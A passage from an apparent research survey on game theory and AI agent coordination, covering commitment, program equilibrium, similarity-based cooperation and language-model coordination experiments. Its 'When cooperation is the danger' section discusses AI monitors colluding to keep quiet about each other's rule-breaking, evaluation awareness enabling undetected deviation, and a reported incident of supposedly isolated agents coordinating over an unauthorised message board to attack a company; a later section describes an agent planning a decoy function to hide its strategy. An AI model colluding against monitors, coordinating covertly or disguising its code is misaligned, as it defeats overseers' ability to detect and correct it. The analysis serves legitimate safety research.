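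A signal that is sometimes missing can do less damage to the leader's advantage than one that is sometimes wrong. Suppose Bagwell's follower sees the leader's move perfectly with probability *q* and otherwise sees nothing, and knows which has happened. If it expects S, it plays S when it sees nothing. A leader who sticks to S gets 5. One who switches to C gets 4 if the follower sees the move and 6 if it doesn't, or 6 − 2*q* on average. S is therefore at least as good when *q* is at least 50%, and the leader keeps its whole advantage without randomising. A follower who sees the move only 60% of the time can sustain this outcome when one with a 99% accurate signal can't, because the follower who sometimes sees nothing can't dismiss a C it does see as an error.

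Observing another agent may also use up resources, such as the computing power needed to read a long program or chain of thought. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't observe the action at all. This is because a follower who is sure that the leader will play S has no reason to check, and once the leader knows this, it plays C instead.

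This result depends on the players being perfectly rational. The value of commitment returns in models where players make mistakes, such as *quantal-response equilibrium*, in which they choose better options more often but not always. It can also return if the follower chooses how closely to observe the leader. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the second player can buy a more or less precise signal of the first player's action.

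### What people do with an unreliable signal

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction by adding noise to their laboratory game. Forty students played with a 1% error rate and another forty with a 10% error rate. Each leader put their move inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the false one on the outside.

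Noise initially made leaders less likely to choose S. In the first round, 15 of 20 chose it with perfect observation, compared with 13 at 1% noise and 7 at 10%. But the leaders then moved away from Bagwell's prediction. By the fifth round, 19 of 20 chose S at 1% noise and 14 of 20 at 10%. Huck and Müller also ran a ten-round session at 10% noise with 22 new students. Three of the 11 leaders chose S in the first round, and nine did in each of the last three rounds. The two who kept choosing C said that it felt less risky.

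The followers' behaviour explains this. Across the noisy sessions, they answered a signal of S with C only 7.5% of the time, less often than followers who had seen the move itself (10.4%). They treated the signal as if it were the move, and the leaders learned this. With Bagwell's payoffs and 10% noise, a leader facing a follower who does this gets on average 4.8 from playing S and 4.2 from playing C.

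Huck and Müller think experienced players may have been playing van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, though they had few observations of followers who received a signal of C. The data fit at least as well with followers simply trusting the signal. In the sessions with 10% noise, followers answered a signal of C with S about one time in eight, whereas in the mixed equilibrium they would do so three times in eight. Trusting the signal is also a small mistake, since a follower who does so against a leader who always plays S averages 1.9 instead of 2.

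*Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002) reports experiments with two firms in which the follower saw the leader's output either perfectly or not at all. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choice, but they didn't fully exploit the advantage. Followers who saw an aggressive choice tended to produce slightly more than their best reply, which hurt leaders and made them more cautious.

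So people can sustain leadership even when the signal is noisy, partly because they don't follow the reasoning that would undo it. An AI agent that trusts what it reads might behave like these students, while one that calculates its best reply exactly might ignore the signal, as Bagwell's follower does.

### Changing behaviour without changing appearance

An agent reading another's program must be able to tell from the visible part how the program will behave. Duclaux and colleagues address this with the theorem on undetectable deviations described at the start, which concerns an agent swapping its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent.

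Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, with player 1 taking action *a* and player 2 taking action *b*. If player 1 has undetectable deviations, it could submit a program that looks the same to player 2's program but plays the best reply to *b*. Player 2's program would still play *b*. Since player 1 can't gain by switching programs in an equilibrium, *a* must already be a best reply to *b*. If player 2 also has undetectable deviations, *b* must be a best reply to *a* for the same reason, so (*a*, *b*) is an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

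In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if even one player can deviate undetected, both players defect in every equilibrium where neither randomises. The player who can deviate undetected must be defecting, and the other defects too because it would get −1 by cooperating and could get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot. Making one agent fully readable therefore doesn't help if the other can change its behaviour undetected. Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt are different because their good outcomes are equilibria of the ordinary game, and they remain equilibria even if neither program can observe the other.

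A player can always deviate undetected only if its opponent can't tell too many of its programs apart. Each group of programs that look the same to the opponent must include at least one program for every action the player might want to take. With eight programs and two actions, the opponent can therefore distinguish at most four groups. If it can distinguish five, at least one group contains a single program, and the player can't replace that program without the opponent noticing.

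Test results leave room for such deviations, and Duclaux and colleagues connect this room to *evaluation awareness*, an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

An agent may need only a little information about another agent, if it is the right information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study agents that observe a single number measuring how differently the two make the decision at hand. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base. Using a single number also avoids a practical problem. If two neural networks had to read each other, at least one would have to take in a network at least as large as itself.

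Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, with one point added to every payoff. Each designer chooses a threshold for their agent, which cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent and uniformly from 0 to 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first agent cooperates when its noise is at most 1/4 (25% of the time) and the second when its noise is at most 1/2 (50% of the time).

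If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one designer lowers its threshold by a small amount *x* to defect more often. The gap is now *x*, so that agent cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x* and the other with probability 1 − *x*. With the payoffs used here, the designer gains 2*x* by cooperating less but loses 3*x* because the other agent cooperates less. The designer's payoff therefore falls from 2 to 2 − *x*.

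Noise doesn't undermine this equilibrium as it does the one in Bagwell's game. Bagwell's follower gains nothing by responding to the signal, since the leader has already moved. Here an agent that stops responding to the signal also becomes less similar to its partner, so the partner cooperates less.

The distribution of the noise still affects how much cooperation is possible. If the noise is spread evenly, as in this example, and cooperating gives the other player at least twice what the cooperator gives up, any shared threshold up to the maximum noise is an equilibrium. The agents might therefore always cooperate, or cooperate only, for example, 40% of the time. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If the noise instead follows a bell curve, and cooperating gives the other player exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, the agents cooperate at most half the time.

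Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, agents can sustain the same range of outcomes as they can with full access to each other's code. Even a measure with only two values, "same" and "different", is enough. But the proof tailors the measure to the outcome. Its value is "same" only when both designers submit the intended policies, so one bit is enough for an agent to recognise the right opponent.

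More natural similarity measures rule out many of these outcomes. In symmetric games like this Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets several intuitive conditions, including that nothing looks more similar to an agent than a copy of itself. This eases the problem of choosing among equilibria, which full transparency makes worse.

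Agents may still fail to find the good equilibrium. When Oesterheld and colleagues had two randomly initialized neural networks take turns learning a best reply to each other, the networks usually ended in mutual defection. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation. Other researchers have since tried similarity signals on language models (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026).

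A similarity signal has to concern the decision the agents are about to make. Two agents built from the same model may look identical to each other even though one has private instructions to defect. Their shared origin does not protect the other agent from this undetectable deviation.

### Programs with a blurred view of each other

To study the range between no transparency and full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues gave programs a *belief* about their opponent, a list of probabilities for which program it might be. They adapted the eight programs from their full-transparency experiments to use this belief. For each possible opponent, a program works out whether it would cooperate if it knew it faced that opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its *caution*.

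DupocBot, for example, cooperates with three of the eight programs: CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and itself. If it knows nothing about its opponent, it gives each program a probability of 12.5%, so those three total 37.5%. With a caution of 0.5, it defects. If it instead gives a probability of 50% to facing another DupocBot and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven programs, the three total about 64%, and it cooperates. But it then loses its guarantee against exploitation, because the opponent may be DefectBot.

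Each belief gives the most weight to the programs closest to the actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured the closeness of two programs in two ways. The *behavioural* measure counts how many of the eight programs the two treat differently. The *syntactic* measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the longer one. A separate setting controls how sharply the belief concentrates on close matches.

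The two measures were compared by calculating the *transparency level*, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's program that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information (the answers to three yes-or-no questions), so a signal that provides 1.5 bits on average has a transparency level of 0.5.

They then varied transparency in steps of 0.01, computed the equilibria and repeated their population simulations. This table shows the lowest transparency level at which they found an equilibrium with full cooperation:

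| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and every simulated population reaches it. A program changes its action only when the total probability crosses its caution level, so a small improvement in the signal can turn defection into cooperation.

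More cautious programs need clearer signals. At a caution of 1, only full transparency is enough, because any unclear signal leaves some probability that the other program is one such as DefectBot.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every transparency level, but no simulated population ended in it at or above the threshold. Below the threshold, almost all populations did. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where populations kept cycling among four programs and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

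### How far to trust the thresholds

These numbers apply to eight very simple programs, all with the same caution level. The transparency level also depends on treating all eight as equally likely beforehand. The thresholds could be different for other programs, or for agents that differ in caution. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency always preserves the outcomes that less transparency can sustain, since new information can also change how programs behave.

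The programs also make poor use of the information they receive. In both versions of the experiment, the actual opponent always has the highest probability on the list unless the signal is completely uninformative. A program that picked the most likely candidate would therefore identify its opponent exactly, even at a transparency of 0.01. The thresholds show how much blurring this voting rule can tolerate, and cleverer agents might be able to cooperate with far less information.

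The results also depend on the unsolved question about proof length mentioned earlier. How DupocBot treats two other programs, DBot and EBot, depends on whether it can prove that a search for a proof will fail. A program could check every proof up to the length limit and report that it found nothing, but a proof that the search fails may have to be longer than that limit.

Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that it will defect, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. So the search must fail and the program defects, but no proof that it defects fits within the limit. A few extra steps would turn any proof that the search fails into a proof that the program defects, so a proof that the search fails must also exceed the limit, or fall short of it by no more than those few steps.

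Nobody knows whether the proofs that DupocBot needs are short enough. The thresholds in the table are for the case where they aren't. If they are, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues therefore claim a single threshold only for the case where the proofs are too long.

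The experiments suggest that agents can sometimes cooperate with much less than a full view of each other, and that a small change in what they see can determine whether they cooperate. The specific figures shouldn't guide decisions about real AI systems.

### When cooperation is the danger

Cooperation between the two charitable funds would benefit everyone involved, but Duclaux and colleagues consider cases where cooperation between AI agents works against the people who deployed them. They define *collusion* as coordination on an outcome that the agents prefer (and their preferences may be misaligned) but that defeats the purpose of the arrangement.

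Several proposals for making AI safer rely on agents checking one another. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. In *oversight*, one system monitors another's work. Suppose two agents have each broken a rule, and each can report the other or keep quiet. If each does better by reporting, no matter what the other does, but both would prefer that neither reports than that both do, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, cooperating means keeping quiet and defecting means reporting, so the operator wants both agents to defect.

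For an operator, the results above describe a risk, because anything that lets agents recognise partners who will keep quiet could help them collude. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat transparency as something a designer can choose. They borrow from *information design*, the branch of economics that studies how to influence people's behaviour by controlling what they know. An operator might hide each agent's code and reasoning from the other agents while still reading both itself.

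Hiding agents' code may not be enough to prevent them from cooperating. In the experiments, programs with a caution of 0.5 reached full cooperation when a syntactic signal removed only 7% of their uncertainty, about a fifth of a bit. An operator usually won't know how cautious its agents are, so it can't tell how much information is safe to reveal. The work on similarity suggests that two copies of one model may already have the signal they need if they know they are copies. Using different models as worker and monitor would weaken that signal.

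Limiting what agents see also has a drawback, since the same information lets them cooperate when people want them to. An operator who stops two monitors from recognising each other as partners may also stop two scheduling assistants from finding a time to meet. Duclaux and colleagues don't offer a way to permit one kind of cooperation while preventing the other.

Agents may also coordinate without reading each other's code or reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, messages alone give purely self-interested agents no reason to cooperate.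 But agents that share a goal, or care about one another's success, don't face that game's payoffs, and restricting their access to each other's code won't stop them from coordinating by message.

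## Do language models coordinate by anticipating one another?

Language models from different companies normally can't read each other's code or private reasoning, so they have to predict each other from the situation, past behaviour and general information about language models.

To coordinate by anticipation, a model must predict what the other agent will do and act on that prediction. Stackelberg reasoning also requires the model to predict how the other agent's choice would change in response to the model's own. Most experiments test only the simpler ability.

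### A leader and a follower who choose prompts

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) adapts the leader-and-follower model to language models. The leader chooses a *reasoning prompt*, an instruction on how its language model should approach the task, and the model then writes a message, with some randomness. The follower reads the message and chooses its own reasoning prompt, and its model produces an action.

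Zhu defines two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the leader knows the follower's language model, way of reasoning and private information, so it can work out the likely response to any message. In the other, the leader has only a conjecture about the follower, chosen from a family of possible followers. One possible follower might react strongly to deadlines, for example, and another might distrust unfamiliar links. This second equilibrium requires that the leader's prompt be the best one given its conjecture, and that the conjecture fit the follower's actual behaviour as closely as any in the family, averaged over the messages the leader sends.

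A conjecture can pass this test and still be wrong about messages the leader never sends. In the Stag Hunt, suppose the leader believes the follower will hunt hare whatever happens. The leader therefore hunts hare, the follower does the same, and each gets 7. The belief fits everything the leader has seen, but if the leader had hunted stag, the follower would have done so too, and each would have got 9. Only a leader that sometimes hunts stag by chance would discover the mistake.

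Zhu doesn't prove that either kind of equilibrium always exists, and assumes that both sides choose their prompts optimally. The paper's example is an attacker whose model writes fake emails to a professor. The model produces one particular email with probability 0.94, and the professor clicks on its link with probability 0.27, so the attack succeeds through this email about 25% of the time. Zhu assumed these probabilities to illustrate the definitions.

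### Making a best reply to a belief

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on three games in which players choose simultaneously.

In the *beauty contest*, players pick numbers from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is two-thirds and a player expects an average of 50, it should pick about 33. If it expects the others to pick 33, it should pick about 22, and so on down towards 0. In the *money request game*, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 extra units. The third game is a table of payoffs with six options per player and no story. The models couldn't have memorised it because it was new.

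The researchers first told the models how many steps ahead their opponent would think. Most models could find the best reply even when this took many steps, and reasoning models did better than the others. Many of the mistakes in the beauty contest were in arithmetic.

The models then had to form their own beliefs. In 100 runs of the beauty contest per model, most models usually stopped after three or four steps of reasoning, although they could go further. How far they went also depended on the opponent. Against a human, o3 stopped after about two steps on average, but against another language model it nearly always went straight to the equilibrium. All eight models did so when told they were playing against themselves. Some reasoned that a language model trained on human data would think one step further than a person, so they should go further still.

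This is good evidence that models can predict an opponent's choice and act on the prediction, but their own choice couldn't affect the one they were predicting. The six-option game could have tested for Stackelberg reasoning, because the two players always receive the same payoff. One outcome gives each of them 96, more than any other, so a player using Stackelberg reasoning would choose it immediately. Players who start by assuming a random opponent and reason in steps from there can miss it. If both go six steps deep, they aim for different equilibria and get only 18 each. The researchers told the models to reason in steps, so the results don't show whether any of them would have used Stackelberg reasoning without that instruction.

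The models were also bad at randomising. The only equilibrium of the money request game requires players to choose at random among the numbers from 15 to 20, but each model kept choosing the same number or the same few. An opponent who knows that a model always asks for 19 can ask for 18 and get 38. Such a model would also struggle to keep a leader's advantage when observation is noisy, because the mixed equilibrium that preserves it, described earlier, requires the leader to play its other move occasionally.

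### Predicting a partner without using the prediction

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games. In their version of the Battle of the Sexes, when both players choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People often solve this game by taking turns. When GPT-4 played against a simple program that alternated between the options, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time.

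When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternating pattern from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when the researchers described the game as one between two other players. But it didn't use these predictions when choosing its own moves. It could have earned 8.5 points per round instead of 5 by alternating too.

Insisting on a favourite option makes sense for a leader whose partner will adapt. This program ignored GPT-4's choices, so insisting could not change its moves. GPT-4 also did not change its behaviour in the last round, and Akata and colleagues suggest that it may have been unable to use backward induction.

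The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call *social chain-of-thought*. GPT-4 began alternating in round 5, and its rate of matching the program rose from 50% to 80%. In an experiment with 195 people, those playing the Battle of the Sexes against this version coordinated with it more often and scored about 0.7 points more per round than those playing against ordinary GPT-4.

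GPT-4 is long out of date, and many newer models reason before answering without being told to. But the experiment shows why researchers need to test models' choices as well as their predictions.

### Learning a partner's strategy

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studies agents that play the same game repeatedly with no fixed end. Each agent has a list of strategies its partner might be using and updates the probability of each after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays its best reply to it. Kang includes the random draw because language models also choose their outputs partly at random.

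Kang proves that such agents eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem requires that the partner's actual strategy be on the list, and that experience eventually rule out any others that would call for a different reply. It also excludes certain games of conflict. It doesn't determine how long the agents will take or which equilibrium they will reach, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they could end up defecting forever.

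Agents that predict only their partner's next move also settle down, but to an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kang uses, both agents get 3 points if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5. Suppose the partner punishes a defection by defecting for three rounds. An agent that looks only one round ahead will defect to gain 2 points. An agent that looks further ahead sees that it would then lose at least 3 points in each of the next three rounds. Even if the game has only a 75% chance of continuing after each round, the expected loss is at least 5.2 points, which outweighs the gain. Looking further ahead is close to Stackelberg reasoning, because the agent chooses its action by considering how its partner will reply.

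Kang tested the theory with pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. They played five games, including the Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game between a buyer and a seller who may offer poor quality. Each game had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. The model either answered directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted its partner's next move before choosing its own, or named its partner's strategy from a list. In the last case, a separate program then simulated possible plans against that strategy and chose the best.

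This table shows how often play matched an equilibrium in rounds 190 to 200. The "cooperative target" is a cooperative pattern that the prompt described.

| Method | Any equilibrium | Cooperative target | Cooperative target when payoffs are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Name the strategy, then simulate replies | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

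The difference between the methods supports Kang's argument that looking one move ahead isn't enough to sustain cooperation. But the prompt also encouraged the model to predict that its partner would follow the cooperative pattern, and the separate program calculated the consequences of each plan. The experiment therefore shows that a system built around a language model can anticipate replies, but it doesn't show that Qwen does so by itself.

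### Stackelberg reasoning or concern for the other side?

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Each model played against itself without communicating. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases.

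These results help to separate Stackelberg reasoning from other explanations, because it leads to good outcomes in some games and bad ones in others. This table compares how often models reached the best total with what would happen if both players always used Stackelberg reasoning:

| Game | Both use Stackelberg reasoning | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
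| Stag Hunt | 100% | 57% | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 47% | 98% | 18% | 27% |
| Chicken | 0% | 77% | 92% | 91% | 36% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0% | 47% | 68% | 57% | 40% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall results, but they don't fit Stackelberg reasoning. It nearly always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually avoided a clash in Chicken. Gemini 3 Flash's results fit better in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in Chicken. Qwen3 8B's results come closest to the whole pattern, but it is one of the smallest models tested and far from consistent, so this could be a coincidence.

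Concern for both sides explains the successes better. Cobben and colleagues had another language model classify 12,255 written explanations from four of the models. Reasoning about everyone's total welfare appeared 21 percentage points more often when the players reached the best outcome, and reasoning about the worst-off player appeared 13 points more often. Reasoning about maximising one's own payoff appeared 27 points less often. However, the classification had no category for predicting the other player's reply, so it didn't measure how often the models did this.

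The story around the game also affected the models' choices. When the researchers removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma and gave only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Stackelberg reasoning uses only the payoffs, so it can't explain why a story would make models cooperate.

Chicken offers clearer evidence that models act on predictions about each other. In a follow-up with six models, both players went straight in 6% of cases. This rose to 26% when the prompt let them exchange messages, and to 38% when it described a binding contract. When the prompt indicated that the other player would swerve, models often went straight, which is the best reply to a player who swerves. But the other player had the same information and the same incentive to go straight, so a model that reasoned one step further could have predicted that both would do so.

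Adding a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player was the most successful change across all the games. It raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. With a mediator, the players have less need to work out each other's choices.

### Matching because of shared training

Models with similar training may make the same choice simply because they have the same habits. Cobben and colleagues included a game in which players must choose the same option out of two. Models given the numerical payoffs matched 85% of the time, but shuffling the order of the options reduced the rate by 10.5 percentage points on average. Some models had evidently matched by picking whichever option came first. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, so they seem to have relied more on what the options meant.

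An online experiment, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, tested models from five companies: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each received 75 short prompts, such as "an island", and had to guess what the others would answer. A model earned one point for each other model that gave the same answer, up to 4 per prompt. Average scores ranged from 1.64 to 1.84, so any two models agreed on about 43% of the prompts on average. All five answered 7 for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" for a minor lake. But when asked for an AI model, Grok 4 answered "Grok".

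Stackelberg reasoning doesn't help here, because matching on 7 gives the same payoff as matching on 3. Players need a *focal point*, Schelling's term for an option that stands out to everyone. In its written reasoning, Claude looked for one by considering which island other models would be likely to choose.

Commenters on the experiment pointed out that it had no baseline. If the models also choose 7 when nobody has asked them to match, their agreement may come from similar training data rather than from anticipating each other. Giving them the same prompts without the scoring rule would help separate these explanations. The difference matters when a model is paired with an unfamiliar partner, because a habit from training produces agreement only if the partner has it too.

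### Systems designed around anticipation

Some developers build anticipation into teams of models. *From Debate to Equilibrium*, a 2025 paper, introduces a system called ECON, in which each model forms beliefs about what the others will do and chooses the response with the highest expected reward. This replaces the many messages the models would otherwise exchange before agreeing on an answer. A central component then produces the final answer. Across six benchmarks, ECON did 11.2% better on average than earlier multi-model methods while using 21.4% less computing power. It worked with up to nine models.

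ECON uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to move its agents toward a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each agent makes the best reply to its beliefs about the others. Its success shows that beliefs can replace some communication within a team designed to work together. Models trained separately by different companies may have less accurate beliefs about each other.

In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) arrange the models in a sequence. Each model sees earlier work before adding its own, so a model in the middle follows those before it and leads those after it. Each model may *free-ride*, saving effort by relying on the others. To discourage this, Liang and colleagues add a bonus to each model's reward that depends on the quality of its own work multiplied by the team's final score. They prove that if the bonus and the penalty for failure are large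 enough, only one equilibrium survives backward induction, and every model contributes in it.

They tested the method on three small models (SmolLM2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3). When each model saw only the previous model's work, the new reward raised accuracy from 72% to 78% on a general-knowledge test and from 79% to 93% on school mathematics.

Seeing more of the earlier contributions didn't always help. In the main experiment, models that saw only the previous contribution scored 75% on general knowledge, compared with 69% for models that saw all of them. On programming problems, models that saw all of them did better, scoring 74% compared with 67%. The order of the models often mattered more. General-knowledge accuracy was at most 56% when the smallest model went last and at least 69% when either of the others did.

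It isn't clear how much anticipation contributes to these results. The bonus gives each model a good reason to do its part whatever it expects from the others. The order may matter simply because the last model writes the final answer and no other model can correct its mistakes.

### Leaders in teams of agents

Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. They attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group feels less responsible because others are present. The teams tested their work less often and were less likely to fix a harm they had discovered. In one analysis, the single agent's safety score was 0.24 higher than the team's, and 84% of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the agents tested for, discovered and fixed problems.

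Anticipation could cause this kind of failure. Suppose two agents can each check for a fault. An agent loses 1 point by checking, and both lose 3 points if a fault goes undetected. As in Chicken, an agent using Stackelberg reasoning would leave the checking to the other, and if both do so, both lose 3 points. The study doesn't show that its agents reasoned this way, but a team with this problem would benefit from a rule about who has to act.

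Srinivasan and colleagues tried such a rule by naming one agent the safety lead. This raised the team's score by 0.26, making the team about as safe as the single agent. Combining the lead with a published safety specification raised the score by 0.32. The specification alone helped less, apparently by making agents more cautious in individual decisions without making them test or fix more. Group chat also helped in this analysis, but not reliably across the study.

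The safety lead is a leader in the everyday sense of being responsible for a task, and need not act first. The specification is closer to a Stackelberg leader's move, because a coordinator publishes it before the other agents decide. Its effect depends on whether they follow it.

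## Can language models read and use one another's strategies?

In most of the experiments above, each model had to guess how the other agent would decide. Other researchers have let agents read each other's decision procedures, but this helps only if the agents understand what they read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Analysing unfamiliar code was so hard that the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly.

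*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. Language models can make sense of ordinary programs that were not written to be analyzed, but without the certainty of a proof.

### Reading code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models can read strategies written as code, using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Each model read a program and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction. To stop models from recognising famous strategies by name, the researchers removed the comments and class names, and in the hardest version they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless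 string.

OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time without the class names and 84% of the time in the hardest version. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88% and 82% when it reasoned step by step before answering. Reasoning first greatly helped weaker models, raising Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40% to 80%. Programs that randomise were harder to predict. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what models can do now.

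The test covered only what TitForTatBot checks about its opponent. A program that always cooperates and one that retaliates both give the same result on that check, although only the first is safe to exploit. DupocBot has to predict whether the other program will cooperate with DupocBot itself, which the test didn't cover. Errors also add up when both agents have to read each other correctly. If each is right 88% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right only 77% of the time.

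### Writing programs that an opponent will read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each run had ten matches of ten rounds. Before each match, each model studied its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one of its own. Each program also received its opponent's current code. The researchers gave the models one of three objectives: to maximise their score, to maximise it as cooperatively as possible, or to maximise it using deception where that helped.

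They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a harder game, the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid. A player gets one point for picking up any coin, but if it picks up a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

Agents of all three kinds generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two kinds moderately exploited cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. GPT-4o classified most of the cooperative agents' programs as defences against the opponent's last program. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they regularly used feints.

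Programs examined the opponent's current code most in the first match, and much less after that. The models were still reacting to each other, since GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But the model now read the opponent's code itself between matches, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it usually wrote some variant of tit for tat, which responds to moves and doesn't need to see any code. These results therefore don't show how much of the cooperation depended on reading code, and they can't show whether the models would have cooperated in a one-round game, which is the subject of the boldest claim in program equilibrium theory.

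In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent learned from its opponent's code that the opponent chased coins by a fixed rule, with no randomness and no reaction to anyone else's program. The agent planned to predict the opponent's next square and pick the move that gave the best difference in score. It also planned to hide this strategy behind a decoy function, with a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

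The finished program falls short of the plan. It lacks the decoy and the comment (the instructions for the coding step forbade comments), so the prediction is plainly visible in the code. The code also appears to mix up the two players' coins when it predicts where the opponent will go. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the agent as simulating its opponent's reply, but the agent predicts the same opponent move for every move it considers. It therefore makes a best reply to a forecast, as the models in the beauty contest did, rather than anticipating how the opponent would respond to its move.

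To see which objectives would spread in a population, the researchers used the same kind of simulation as Duclaux and colleagues. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, even though the agents' code was readable.

A smaller experiment addressed a weakness of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate if the opponent's code was similar enough to their own. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. However, the prompt had suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when the code was hard to judge, so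 two programs that did only this would have cooperated in every round without comparing any code.

### Strategies in plain language

If a model interprets the opponent's code anyway, the players may not need code. In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, the *dictator*, has an endowment of 60 and either shares it equally with the other player, the *recipient*, or keeps all of it. The dictator's decision can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. Every strategy plays as dictator against every strategy, including itself.

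A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, acts as judge by reading both documents, applying the dictator's rule to the recipient and announcing the result. Because these decisions aren't left to whoever wrote the strategies or to agents with something to gain, a strategy is binding, as a submitted program is.

Glass assumes that money has diminishing value and that receiving *v* is worth ln(1 + *v*). Taking everything is worth ln 61, or 4.111, to the dictator and nothing to the recipient. Sharing is worth ln 31, or 3.434, to each. The dictator therefore gives up 0.677 by sharing, and the recipient gains 3.434. The exchange rate, which is the recipient's gain divided by the dictator's loss, is about 5.07, so a strategy comes out ahead if sharing with five others persuades one more to share with it.

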